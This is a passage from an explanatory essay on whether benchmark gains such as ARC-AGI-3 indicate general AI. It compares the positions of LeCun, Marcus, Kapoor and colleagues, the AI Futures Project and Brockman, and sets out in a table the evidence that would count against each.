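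The opposite inference is also weak. The independent ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation's Greg Kamradt called this effectively human parity, and The Next Web rightly treats it as a real advance.

A person with such a result would probably do well at many other things. People's scores on different mental tests correlate, so a short test can tell us something about their general ability. Models don't follow this pattern. On the 100-point scale, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Astra reached parity on ARC-AGI-3, but by Epoch AI's standard even its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, could not do the office work expected of an employee.

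Benchmarks also overrepresent tasks with clear answers, because those are easier to grade, and developers train their models on similar tasks. Lorica points out that METR's finding of a doubled pace has the same limitation. A solved benchmark is strong evidence about the tasks it contains and similar ones, but evidence of general competence has to come from varied work that the developer did not choose. Models have improved rapidly on the Remote Labor Index, so assuming they will stay poor at such work is as risky as assuming they have mastered it.

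### Observations that would change each view

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the case for short timelines into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will quickly transform the world. LeCun doubts that language models can reach superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues reject the claim of rapid transformation and consider the automation of AI research an open question. Brockman's remark is compatible with any of these views because it concerns what to call existing models.

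The deepest factual disagreement is whether gains on checkable tasks will carry over to open-ended ones. If they do, a faster pace at Anthropic brings general AI closer by almost any definition. If they don't, AI could prove theorems and write most of the world's software while still needing people to judge what is true and worth doing. The tests below follow from the stated positions, but the people who hold those positions have not agreed to the tests.

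| View | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Language models cannot reach general AI (Marcus, LeCun) | A system built around one answers most hard factual questions with under 1% false, or learns new physical tasks about as quickly as a person |
| Errors only delay it (AI Futures Project) | 2027 ends with no superhuman AI researcher and no deliberate slowdown, or a repeat of METR's assessment finds the old pace |
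| Institutions set the pace of effects (Kapoor and colleagues) | Organisations in regulated fields hand whole jobs to AI within a year or two of its becoming able to do them |
| General AI has arrived (Brockman) | AI remains worse than people at most economically valuable work, by OpenAI's own definition |

It would be especially informative to repeat Kapoor and colleagues' research test with dozens of questions and with reviewers who don't know which papers are AI-written. If agents' papers passed as often as human ones, the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would become much more plausible. If they kept failing, that forecast would look unlikely to come true, however fast scores on checkable tasks rose.
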